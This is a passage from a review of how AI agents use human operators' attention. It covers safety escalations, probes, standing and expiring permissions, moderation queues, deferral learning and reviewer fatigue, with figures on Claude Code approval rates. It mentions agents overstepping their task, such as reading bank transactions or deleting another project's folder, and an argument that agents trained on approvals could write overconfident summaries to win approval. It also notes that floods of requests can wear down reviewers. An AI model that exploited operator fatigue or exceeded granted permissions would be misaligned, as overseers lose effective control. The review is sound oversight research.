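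Both papers guarantee that the agent never makes an unauthorised change, provided that the agent knows every feature that matters and how each action affects it, and that the operator answers correctly. These assumptions are easier to meet in a small grid than on an office computer. For example, if a clean-up command also erases a log that isn't on the agent's list of features, the agent won't ask about the log.

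### Checking the facts before acting

An agent can sometimes resolve a doubt about safety without using the operator's time, for example by searching its own records. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) studies agents whose memories may be out of date. In one example, an agent remembers that a folder is disposable and that a completion note should go to a certain address. Since then, somebody may have started keeping shared results in the folder, or the address may have changed.

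The agent lists the situations it could be in and discards those that the evidence makes implausible. It acts only if the action is safe in every situation that remains. Otherwise, it runs a *probe*, a check with few side effects, chosen to rule out the situations in which the action would be unsafe. Looking up who owns the folder could settle whether to delete it, and a directory search could settle the address. A general question such as "Are you sure?" might settle neither. If no probe helps enough, the agent waits, refers the decision to someone or does nothing.

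The table shows how the number of probes allowed per task affected the results in a simulation.

| Maximum probes | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed successfully | Fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 95.1% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

If every fallback became a safety escalation, allowing one probe would reduce the operator's load from 528 to 24 escalations per 1,000 tasks. But the benchmark was small, with three to six possible situations per task, and its deterministic probes always returned a correct answer. A person asked a question instead might misunderstand it or not know who owns the folder.

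Choosing the probe carefully mattered more for safety than for finishing tasks. An agent that checked one possibility at random and then acted on its best guess succeeded in 95.2% of tasks but took unsafe actions in 4.8%, nearly twice the rate with targeted probes.

Akewar and Ranjan used conformal prediction to decide which situations to keep from the agent's list, aiming for unsafe actions in at most 5% of tasks. That limit holds only if the original list includes the true situation. When they left the true situation off the list in about 10% of tasks, the rate of unsafe actions rose to 10.1%.

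### Rules that people set in advance

An operator could answer the broad questions before the agent starts work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading bank transactions, went beyond what the task required. One group approved or refused every action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. In a third group, a model decided which actions needed the person's approval.

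The group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the unnecessary actions, compared with 60% for the group that judged every action. Overly broad "allow" rules explain little of this gap. Of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead under standing rules, 15 ran automatically, and people approved the other 133 when the agent asked. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so for most rules they still had to decide each time the agent asked. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once the time spent setting them was included.

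The study can't show why people with standing rules approved more, and Yan added participants to that group after random assignment had ended. But the popularity of "ask" makes sense because three of the categories contained both necessary and unnecessary actions, so "allow" would have permitted too much and "never" would have blocked useful work. Yan suggests that agents propose narrower rules after repeated approvals. For example, an agent could offer to stop asking about messages to one familiar recipient but keep asking about new ones.

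### Turning approvals into standing permissions

Many agents already reuse approvals, often crudely. According to *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026), Codex records the beginning of an approved command, Gemini CLI records the root command, and Goose records only which tool the agent used. An operator may therefore approve many actions after considering only one.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that makes the scope visible. ConLeash describes each action by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the action does to it. When the agent asks to read a file, the operator can approve that file, its folder or a larger part of the project. Later actions go ahead without a prompt if they stay within an approved boundary on all four counts, so permission to read a folder doesn't cover deleting it.

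The researchers replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers and found 291 actions that crossed a boundary. For example, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another. ConLeash caught 278 of the crossings. Standing permission for a whole tool caught none, since it never prompts again after the first approval. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers used the system's own definition of a boundary to identify crossings, and not every crossing does harm.

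On 984 partly synthetic tasks, ConLeash made the right decision at 98.2% of steps. In tasks that used several services, it was right at 95.7% of steps, but only 82.6% of those tasks had no errors. Many of the errors were unnecessary prompts, which waste attention but don't endanger anything.

Narrower options also made people more willing to grant lasting permission. In a study with 16 participants, people chose "always allow" in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. Existing permissions covered 41.9% of the agent's actions, so those actions needed no answer from participants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and survey responses from software practitioners, recommends that boundaries still apply when the plan changes.

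### Predicting what the operator would allow

Another approach infers permission without asking the operator to approve a rule. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the decisions of 205 people to predict whether each would let an agent share a given piece of data. The model was right 67% of the time without any history from the person concerned, and just one to four earlier examples raised its accuracy by 10.8%. The full method reached 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% on high-confidence predictions alone.

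An accuracy of 94.4% means 56 wrong decisions in every 1,000. Accuracy also gives the same weight to sharing a card number against someone's wishes as to withholding a harmless detail. An agent could use such predictions to decide which permission to propose, while leaving decisions about irreversible disclosures to the operator.

Past approvals can also be a poor guide to what is safe. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' decisions with 14,682 choices people made about smartphone apps. The models matched a person's choices more closely when they took that person's stated preferences into account, but following those preferences strictly could be less safe, because people tend to grant too much access.

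### Taking a permission back

In the folder example, noticing the first loss made a risky broad question worthwhile only because the agent then went back to asking. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system in which permissions can overlap, so withdrawing one doesn't necessarily end the access it gave. For example, an operator who withdraws permission for the folder may have forgotten an older permission that covers the whole disk.

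Standing permissions also stop the agent from getting labels that might reveal a mistake. Suppose the approval for the build files was too permissive and the operator reviews a random 5% of deletions afterwards. If 2% of the files are needed by somebody, the operator would first find a bad deletion after the agent had deleted about 1,000 files on average. By then, the agent would have deleted about 20 needed files, at a cost of $4,000.

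Making the permission expire limits the damage more directly. If it lapsed after 50 files, the agent would delete one needed file on average after a wrong answer before it had to ask again, and renewal would cost another $6 of the operator's time. The renewal request should list what the agent deleted under the old permission, because an operator who sees only the original question will probably give the same answer.

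## When requests wait in a queue

A request to renew a permission takes three minutes of the operator's time, but it can cause much more than three minutes of total delay when other requests are waiting. Suppose the operator answers requests in the order they arrive and has no free moment between nine o'clock and noon. A renewal that joins the queue at nine makes each of the 30 requests behind it wait three minutes longer, which adds up to 90 minutes of delay. On a quiet morning, the same renewal might not delay any other requests. When the agent decides whether a request is worth the operator's time, it should therefore consider the length of the queue as well as the budget for the day.

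Delay is harmful for informative queries as well as safety escalations, because the agent may keep making a mistake until the answer corrects it.

### Three decisions about every post

Social networks deal with this problem on a huge scale. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's report of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, which is four million posts for each reviewer. In their model, at most one new post arrives in each period, and the platform makes three decisions:

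1. It keeps the new post or removes it.
2. It sends the post to human reviewers or relies on its own decision.
3. It chooses which waiting post the reviewers look at next.

A harmful post does damage in every period it stays online, and wrongly removing a harmless post causes a loss in every period it stays down. The platform can see a post's type, such as text or video, but only a reviewer can tell whether it is harmful. The reviewer's verdict corrects the platform's decision and provides a label for judging later posts of the same type, so every review is both a safety escalation and an informative query.

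Sending the reviewers every post works badly, and so does sending them none. Suppose one post arrives each period, but the reviewers finish a review only every other period on average. If the platform sends them nothing, it misses the chance to have half the posts checked. If it sends them everything, the queue grows by about one post every two periods. Once 400 posts are waiting, a new one waits about 800 periods, and by then most people who were going to see it already have.

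### The queue as a price

Lykouris and Weng's rule for sending a post compares what a review would save with the number of similar posts already waiting. Let r be the expected loss per period if the platform makes the better of its two automatic decisions, ℓ the number of periods in which people view the post, and Q the number of posts of the same kind in the queue. The platform sends the post for review if

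β · r · ℓ ≥ Q.

The weight β is 1/√(K · ℓ_max), where K is the number of kinds of post and ℓ_max is the longest lifetime. When reviewers are free, they choose the kind with the largest product of queue length and review speed, and review the post of that kind that has waited longest.

The following invented example has four kinds of post and a longest lifetime of 400 periods, so β is 1/40. A mistake of either type adds 1 to the loss each period.

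| Kind of post | Chance it is harmful | Lifetime | Expected loss without review | Weighted loss | Send if this many or fewer are waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political joke | 50% | 400 | 200 | 5 | 5 |
| Suspected scam | 90% | 400 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Comment on a live event | 50% | 80 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Holiday photo | 2% | 400 | 8 | 0.2 | 0 |

The suspected scam is the most likely to be harmful, but the platform removes it automatically, so a review helps only in the one case in ten when it is harmless. The holiday photo goes to a reviewer only when no other holiday photo is waiting.

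The queue length serves the same purpose as the multiplier λ in the budget problem. It rises when requests arrive faster than people can answer them and falls as people catch up, so unlike a fixed threshold, it adjusts to demand without anyone having to forecast it.

The choice of β balances two losses. A small β leaves too many posts unreviewed, and a large one makes the queue too long. Lykouris and Weng measure regret per period against a benchmark that divides the reviewers' capacity as well as possible and makes no post wait. If that benchmark can't save capacity from one period for another, and the expected size of a post's cost is at most 1 per period, their proof limits the average regret to

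1/β + K(β · ℓ_max + 1).

In the example, the bound is 40 + 44 = 84. With lifetimes 100 times as long and β reset to match, it is 804, only about ten times as large. Some regret of this kind is unavoidable. The paper constructs a case in which every fixed, deterministic policy has an average regret of at least √ℓ_max/6, even when the expected cost of every kind of post is known.

In a simulation of 500,000 periods in which the number of reviewers alternated between nine and two, the rule's regret stayed close to zero for lifetimes from 50 to 500 periods. The five alternatives ignored the queue, and their regret generally grew in proportion to the lifetime. One of them adjusted to the number of posts and reviewers in each period, so knowing the expected workload did not make up for ignoring the number of posts waiting.

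### Why optimism doesn't produce enough labels

This rule requires the platform to know r for every kind of post. When it doesn't, the standard remedy is to use an optimistic estimate, as in *Bandits with Knapsacks*. The platform assumes that a review would save as much as is plausible given the labels so far, which favours kinds of post with few labels.

Lykouris and Weng show that this can fail completely. In their simulation, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. People view each text post for 10,000 periods and each video for 1,000. Only text posts arrive in the first 5,000 periods, and they fill the text queue. After that, 60% of arrivals are text posts and 40% are videos.

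With β set to about 0.007, the text queue can grow to at least 36 posts. The video queue stops growing at eight, even if the platform assumes the largest possible loss for every video. Texts and videos take equally long to review, so the reviewers always turn to the longer queue and never see a video. With no labels for videos, the platform estimates that they do no harm on average and keeps them all.

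The reviewers' choice makes sense for each post taken alone, because reviewing a text reduces the loss by about 5,000 and reviewing a video by at most 1,000. But the label on a video also helps with decisions about later videos. Keeping a video instead of removing it adds 900 to the expected loss, and about 38,000 videos arrive during the simulation, so the missing labels add about 34 million to the loss. The optimistic estimate, however generous, leaves this out because it covers only the current post. In the formula for an informative query, this is the same as setting the number of later decisions to zero.

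This failure matters beyond one contrived example because optimism is a common way to encourage exploration. Lykouris and Weng describe a published method that relies on a similar kind of optimism, and its developers report using it at scale at Meta. The size of the failure depends on how long videos last. In the simulations, the extra regret was small when videos had very short lifetimes, because each mistake did little damage. It disappeared when videos lasted nearly as long as texts, because reviewers then started to see some videos.

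### A learning queue with room for one

The remedy is a second queue for posts whose labels would improve later decisions. A post enters this *learning queue* if the queue is empty and the platform can't yet tell whether posts of that kind do more harm than good on average. Reviewers always take the post in the learning queue first. Everything else follows the optimistic rule.

The test for entry uses the average cost of the kind, which is positive if posts of that kind are harmful on balance. After n labels, the margin of error at period t is

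√(8 · ln t / n),

if the costs have a spread of 1. The kind qualifies as long as the range of plausible averages extends beyond a small tolerance on both sides of zero. For the videos, the true average is 0.9, so near the end of the simulation about 110 labels would be enough to settle the question. That is 0.3% of the videos. If the true average were 0.1, it would take about 8,000 labels. The number of labels grows quickly as the average approaches zero, but the cost of choosing the wrong automatic decision shrinks at the same time.

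In the simulation, this method learned early on that videos were harmful, and its regret was lower than with optimism alone. Leaving out constants, logarithms and terms that shrink in proportion to 1/T, its average regret over T periods is at most

√(K · ℓ_max) + K · ℓ_max/√T.

The second term, the loss due to learning, shrinks as the job goes on, but the first term, the loss due to queueing, remains however much the platform learns.

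Giving learning priority is a much weaker rule than giving safety strict priority. At any moment, at most one learning request is ahead of the others, and each kind of post stops qualifying once the platform has enough information about it. The total number of learning reviews is therefore limited, whereas escalations can keep arriving forever.

Even with the limit on the queue, reviewers can run short of time for escalations. Another learning request can replace each one they finish, so if many kinds of post are new at once, reviewers may spend nearly all their time on learning requests for a while. That is tolerable in this model, where each period of waiting adds only a little harm. An operator's agents would need an exception for escalations with a deadline, such as a request from an agent that can't safely pause.

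Posts also come in far more than two kinds. With thousands of kinds, each might have only one or two posts waiting, so every queue would look short even if reviewers were far behind. Lykouris and Weng therefore group kinds that take about equally long to review and count all the waiting posts in each group. They also use each label on one kind to update the estimates for kinds with similar features. With both changes, the limit on regret no longer depends on the number of kinds.

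### Reserving reviewers for labelling

A platform could instead set aside a fixed share of its reviewers to label posts outside the main queue. Lykouris and Weng argue that this wastes capacity and can't adapt to changes in demand, but they don't simulate it. Their video example gives a rough estimate of the loss. Reviewers complete about 50,000 reviews, so a 10% share would produce 5,000 labels. Each label would replace a text review that would have saved about 5,000, for a total loss of about 25 million. That is less than the 34 million lost by never labelling videos, but a 1% share would lose only 2.5 million and still supply more than enough labels if most of them went to videos.

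A fixed share can therefore work reasonably well if it is the right size, and the learning queue's main advantage is that nobody has to guess that size. The comparison assumes that the harmfulness of each kind of post stays the same over time. If videos became harmless next year, an agent using the learning queue would be slow to discover the change, because videos would no longer qualify for that queue. In any job where the cases change, a small permanent reserve would probably be worth keeping alongside the learning queue, like the random customs inspections in country T.

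### Learning when to trust an AI's answers

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a similar problem for a language model that answers questions. The model answers each question 20 times, and its confidence is measured by the share of attempts that agree. The system then either gives the user the most common answer or sends the question to an expert. How often answers at each confidence level are right is not known in advance. The system gets feedback only on the questions it sends, once the expert has worked through the queue.

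Let h be the chance that the answer is right and c the cost of a wrong one. The best policy sends the question when

c · (1 − h) > M(b),

where M(b) is the full cost of adding one more question to a queue that already holds b. It includes the expert's time and the extra waiting for everyone affected. In the experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting question costs 0.03 per round. The expert finishes a question in 35% of rounds. In the last round, the formulas imply that the system should send any answer with less than a 69% chance of being right if the queue is empty. With three questions waiting, the threshold is 44%, and with seven it is only 9%.

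While it learns, the system estimates h pessimistically, using the lowest accuracy consistent with the labels so far. This makes it send more questions at first, which produces the labels it needs. If it used the plain average instead, a few lucky answers early on could make it overestimate its accuracy at some level of confidence. It would then stop sending questions at that level and get no more labels to correct the error.

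Pessimism about the model is much like optimism about the value of a review. It is enough here, although optimism failed with the videos, probably because of two differences. First, the videos waited behind other posts indefinitely, while Saketos and colleagues' system controls only what enters the queue and cannot keep passing over one kind of question. Second, labels on videos were also needed to decide whether to keep or remove them. Labels do not change the language model's answer, so the system only has to learn when to send it.

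This method's total regret over T rounds with K levels of confidence grows roughly in proportion to √(KT), so its average regret per round shrinks to zero as T grows. Saketos and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better in general. In Lykouris and Weng's model, average regret doesn't shrink to zero, largely because their benchmark involves no wait for reviews, whereas the benchmark here is subject to the same queue as the learner.

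The experiments used two sets of mathematics questions and one of medical questions, with simulated experts who were always right. On the medical questions, agreement among a model's attempts was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 attempts agreed, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A system that treated the share of agreement as the chance of being right had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning method. The same system was competitive on the mathematics questions, where agreement was more informative. Taking the queue into account made no difference when experts answered every question before the next one arrived, but it usually made a large difference when they were slower.

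### Searching before asking

An agent can keep a question out of the queue altogether by finding the answer itself. Wang and colleagues model several agents that each lack one fact and share a person who answers at most one question per period. In every period, an agent can search its records or carry on with work that doesn't depend on the missing fact. If p is the chance that the fact is in the records and α the chance that a search finds it when it is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

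pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

In the earlier example, with p at 60% and α at 50%, the chance that the next search succeeds starts at 30% and falls to 21% after one failure, 8% after three and 2% after five. Even after the agent has sent its question, a successful search saves a total of 3, made up of the answer charge of 1 and an average wait of two periods. The expected saving exceeds the search charge of 0.1 until five searches have failed, so the agent should keep searching until then while the person is away.

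An agent can do better by asking sooner when it has other work to do. If it still has costs to add up, it can send its question and add them up while it waits, whereas searching first would delay that work. An agent with nothing else to do would lose time waiting, so it may as well search first. In one example, a single unit of other work changes the best first step from searching to asking and raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Allowing agents to withdraw questions can have the same effect, because an agent can then ask early and still search. The number of questions an agent sends is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses human attention.

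### Why no ranking of single requests is enough

The simplest way to run a shared queue is to score each request on its own urgency and prospects, then answer the highest-scoring request first. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always right, using an example with three tasks that each need one fact. Task A costs 4 for each period of delay, and its fact has a 75% chance of being in the records. Task B costs 1 per period and has a 10% chance. Task C costs 0.5 per period and has no chance. The person is always available, and one search finds any fact that is in the records. The table shows the expected total cost when the person answers each task first and the agents do as well as possible after that.

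| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With two tasks, A should go first because it is more urgent. When C is added, B should go first, although A and B have not changed. If the person answers A, B's search will probably fail, and both B and C will need the person in the next period. If the person answers B while A searches, A's search will probably succeed, leaving the person free for C. Any score that depends only on A and B would rank them the same way in both cases.

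### The cost of sharing one person

Wang and colleagues' solution is to calculate how much each pair of tasks costs the other by sharing the person. Let V_i be the lowest expected cost of task i if it had its own person, and V_ij the lowest expected cost of tasks i and j if they share one. The *pairwise price of attention* is

Δ_ij = V_ij − V_i − V_j.

When neither task has other work to do or any chance of finding the fact it needs, this loss is the lower of the two tasks' losses per period of delay, multiplied by the average wait for the person. If those losses are 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so the loss is 2.

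The method estimates the future cost of a set of tasks by adding up all the single costs and pairwise prices. It then picks the step with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost. In the three-task example, the estimated total without pairwise prices is 7.20 for answering A first and 7.235 for answering B first, which would favor A. But answering A leaves a 90% chance that B and C will compete for the person, which adds 0.45 at a pairwise price of 0.5. Answering B leaves only a 25% chance that A and C will compete, which adds 0.125 at the same price. The totals are then 7.65 for A and 7.36 for B, as in the table, so the method picks B first.

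The estimate is exact when at most two tasks still lack a fact. With more, it can be wrong because it ignores effects that involve three or more tasks at once. Once no search can succeed, the method's cost is at most twice the lowest possible. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was much closer to the lowest possible.

| Method | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case |
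|---|---|---|
| Pairwise prices | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Single costs only | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |

Pairwise prices reduced costs by an average of 18% compared with always asking about the most urgent task, 29% compared with searching once, and 31% compared with asking in random order. Most of that gain came from deciding sensibly when each agent should search, since the method without pairwise prices was also close to the optimum. The prices saved more as the number of tasks grew, from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48, mainly by making agents search more and ask less.

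The method requires two inputs, how often the person is available and how likely searches are to succeed. When the availability figure was 20 percentage points too low, the method's average cost was only 0.74% above the optimum, but the worst case rose to about 10%. The method without pairwise prices did slightly better with the same error.

Wang and colleagues also ran a test in which language-model agents chose suppliers and a script played the person. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, using pairwise prices cost 11.2% less on average than using only single costs. That figure is uncertain because the test covered ten sets of tasks and the standard deviation was 27.2%, although the model predicted a similar saving of 9.4%. When the person was always available and searches were expensive, the two methods cost the same.

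These results are about delay. The agents in the model never act on a guess, so they can't cause harm by failing to ask, and each answer helps only the task that needed it. An operator could give a safety escalation a high delay cost, but an hour's wait would still count only as a delay, not as a missed chance to stop a deletion. The model would also value the time zone question only for its effect on today's report. To divide attention between safety and learning, someone would have to include the value of preventing harm and improving later decisions in each task's value before calculating the pairwise prices.

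### One score for each robot

Scores for single requests can still work well in practice. Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, used them to assign operators to delivery robots that travel through waypoints and sometimes get stuck. An operator can free a stuck robot or steer a moving one. This is a *restless bandit* problem because the robots' situations keep changing whether or not anyone helps them.

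Calculating the best assignment for the whole fleet becomes impractical because the number of combined situations grows exponentially with the number of robots. Dahiya and colleagues instead consider each robot alone and imagine a penalty for every step of an operator's help. The *Whittle index* is the penalty at which helping the robot now and leaving it alone are equally good. If one robot's index is 5 and another's is 3, a free operator helps the first. The index is well defined only if raising the penalty never makes help worthwhile in a situation where it wasn't before. This condition held in at least 94% of their randomly generated cases.

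In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, the index rule's loss stayed within a factor of 1.13 of the optimum. With larger fleets, where the optimum couldn't be calculated, the index rule did better than rules that looked one or two steps ahead or compared the immediate advantage of helping each robot. The worst rule sent operators only to robots that were already stuck, which suggests that preventing failures was worth a good deal of the operators' time. The time needed to choose grows only in proportion to the number of robots, and adding a robot doesn't change the indices of the others.

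The index considers a robot's future but not which other robots are waiting, so it can make the same kind of mistake as any other single score. It fell furthest short of the optimum when each operator had many robots. Dahiya and colleagues also assume that each robot's chance of failing, with and without help, is known, and that helping one robot teaches the others nothing. An index is probably good enough for a large fleet of independent robots with known failure rates. For an operator with a handful of agents, some of which could find their own answers, comparing requests in pairs takes little computation and avoids mistakes like answering A before B.

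## When the reviewer tires

In the queueing models, an operator's fiftieth answer of the day is as good as the fifth. If answers actually get worse as the day goes on, each request takes up the operator's time and also makes their later answers less reliable. A question about a time zone may then do harm an hour later, when the tired operator approves a deletion they would have stopped when fresh.

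### When more checking lets more danger through

Emre Turan, in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models an operator who catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews. Each further review lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, until the chance reaches a floor of 20%. At review number ℓ it is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C)).

With C = 25, the operator catches 90% of dangerous actions at the 30th review, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th on.

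Turan applied this curve to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package. A guard program gives each action a risk score, and the agent runs any action below a threshold without asking. A high threshold lets dangerous actions run without review, but a low one sends so many requests that the operator tires and lets dangerous actions through.

| Capacity (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the agent escalates everything |
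|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This is a simulation on 125 actions, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. When operators tire this fast, it is unsurprising that escalating everything does worse. The actions are also much harder than a normal day's work. Turan picked difficult cases, labelled them himself and counted 83 as dangerous, including 52 that only needed somebody's approval. The result also depends on the order of the actions. If the dangerous ones came at regular intervals, about 52% of them would get through under full escalation with the same fatigue curve, instead of 57%.

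With a capacity of C = 25, the best policy still sends the operator 80 actions, more than three times that capacity. This is because the guard can only ask the operator or let the action through unchecked, and a tired operator who catches one danger in five is better than no check. An agent that can safely leave an action undone could instead stop asking when the operator tires.

Operators may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. They agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Real people might agree more or less, but some of the "missed" dangers in the simulation are probably matters of opinion.

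### What a question costs the checks behind it

Suppose an operator with a capacity of 25 receives 40 safety escalations and 20 informative queries in a day. Each request tires the operator equally, and the same curve gives the chance of answering a query correctly. The table shows how the order of requests affects the average error rates.

| Order | Dangers missed | Queries answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
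| Queries first | 32% | 0% |
| Evenly mixed | 21% | 21% |
| Escalations first | 6% | 51% |
| Separate sessions, with a full recovery in between | 6% | 0% |

The operator misses five times as many dangers when the queries come first as when they come last. But when the queries come last, half of the operator's answers are wrong, so they are a poor basis for later decisions. Only resting between sessions protects both the detection of dangers and the accuracy of the answers.

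The same curve can be used to estimate the harm in dollars. Suppose each escalation has a 5% chance of being a danger that would cost $1,000 if missed. A single query placed ahead of all 40 escalations makes the operator two percentage points less reliable on 16 of them, for an expected loss of 16 × 0.02 × 0.05 × $1,000 = $16. The twentieth such query affects 35 escalations and adds an expected loss of $35. These losses are in addition to the value of the operator's time, so a query worth $12 could be a bad one to ask in the morning even if it takes only a few seconds. On a day with 25 requests or fewer, the added loss is zero.

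Request volume can also be exploited, because anyone who can make agents send a flood of harmless requests can wear down the operator's attention.

### A careless approval is a wrong label

An agent that learns from approvals needs to know how much each one is worth. If a proportion p of escalated actions are dangerous, and the operator catches a danger with probability r and approves every safe action, the chance that an approved action is dangerous is

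p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

If p is 10%, approval from a perfectly reliable operator lowers the risk to zero. Approval from an operator who catches half the dangers lowers it to 5.3%, and approval from one at Turan's floor of 20% lowers it only to 8.2%. An agent that records all three actions as "safe" treats the last as certain, even though the approval reduced its risk by less than two percentage points.

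Repeating the question can make this worse. At the floor, a single answer catches about 20% of dangers, but the majority of three independent answers would catch only 10%, because most of the answers are wrong. Stopping the action if any of three people objects would catch 49%. That rule is reasonable for a few severe actions, but it triples the work.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that training on such approvals could create a feedback loop. If developers count approval as success, agents may learn to write confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which people approve even more quickly. This argument is plausible, but it is not a measurement of what any agent has learned. *Let the Agent Do It?* more modestly recommends that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, since they may only reflect fatigue.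 A standing permission based on them would repeat the mistake in every later case it covers.

An agent could instead record how many requests the operator has already answered and give later approvals less weight. The weights would need to be based on measurements of how the operator's reliability falls as requests add up, because guessed weights could make the agent discount good approvals.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

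Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an early Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%.

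If 97% of the commands were harmless, approving 97% would be right, so an approval rate alone can't show that anybody was careless. Better evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

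These figures are much worse than Turan's assumptions. Even the early testers did worse than his floor of 20%, so most of the failure can't be due to a long session. If a fresh operator catches 17% of dangers and a tired one 5%, removing every informative query from the session would help the operator catch at most 12 more dangers in 100. Getting people to read the prompt properly could help them catch far more.

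The test has limits. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may simply have been faster clickers. Anthropic was also promoting an automated alternative, a classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands. People blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

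People appear to think harder about some requests than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The gap doesn't measure vigilance directly, because a person may reject a plan for being a poor solution rather than a dangerous one. But it suggests that people still exercise judgment when an agent asks them about something they can evaluate.

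Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. In jc-aiwiki's summary of the same Anthropic study, the share is above 40% for users with at least 750 sessions, and the rate at which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may therefore be replacing approvals with closer watching rather than giving up supervision, but these figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

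Reviews fail partly because of the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

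### Evidence from medicine

Doctors have dealt with automated warnings for longer than programmers have. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians who received about 1.3 million reminders over three and a half years. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, so two more would roughly halve acceptance. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

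The total number of patients or visits made no clear difference, and newly introduced reminders didn't lose their effect over time. This evidence is observational, and rejecting a reminder is sometimes correct. But it suggests that clutter and repetition are bigger problems than long hours. If the same is true for people reviewing an agent's requests, that is another reason for the agent to ask questions that prevent repeated escalations.

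The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The study compared different nurses at one point in time and relied partly on their own reports, so it can't establish that the alerts caused these differences.

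The strongest evidence that reviewers do not always get worse as a session goes on comes from breast-cancer screening. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women. The share of cancers they detected did not fall over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours. They called back 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th case, while the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The drop in callbacks was mostly among women without cancer, so the experts' accuracy improved.

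The researchers checked whether the later cases were simply easier. In one arm of the trial that supplied the data, two experts read each batch in opposite orders, and both called back fewer women as they went on.

These experts differ from a typical agent's operator in ways that could explain the result. They chose their own pace and breaks, had specialist training and knew that a mistake could be fatal. They also did one task throughout, whereas an agent's prompts often interrupt other work. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a similar result in airport security, where screeners who could work for up to an hour found as many simulated threats as those limited to 20 minutes.

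But becoming less willing to raise an alarm can do harm. In a Norwegian screening programme that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000 women over the first 100 cases, but detected cancers also fell by 0.2 per 1,000. Even that small a drop in detection could be serious for an operator whose rare dangerous case is the loss of a whole database.

### Choosing who decides as the workload grows

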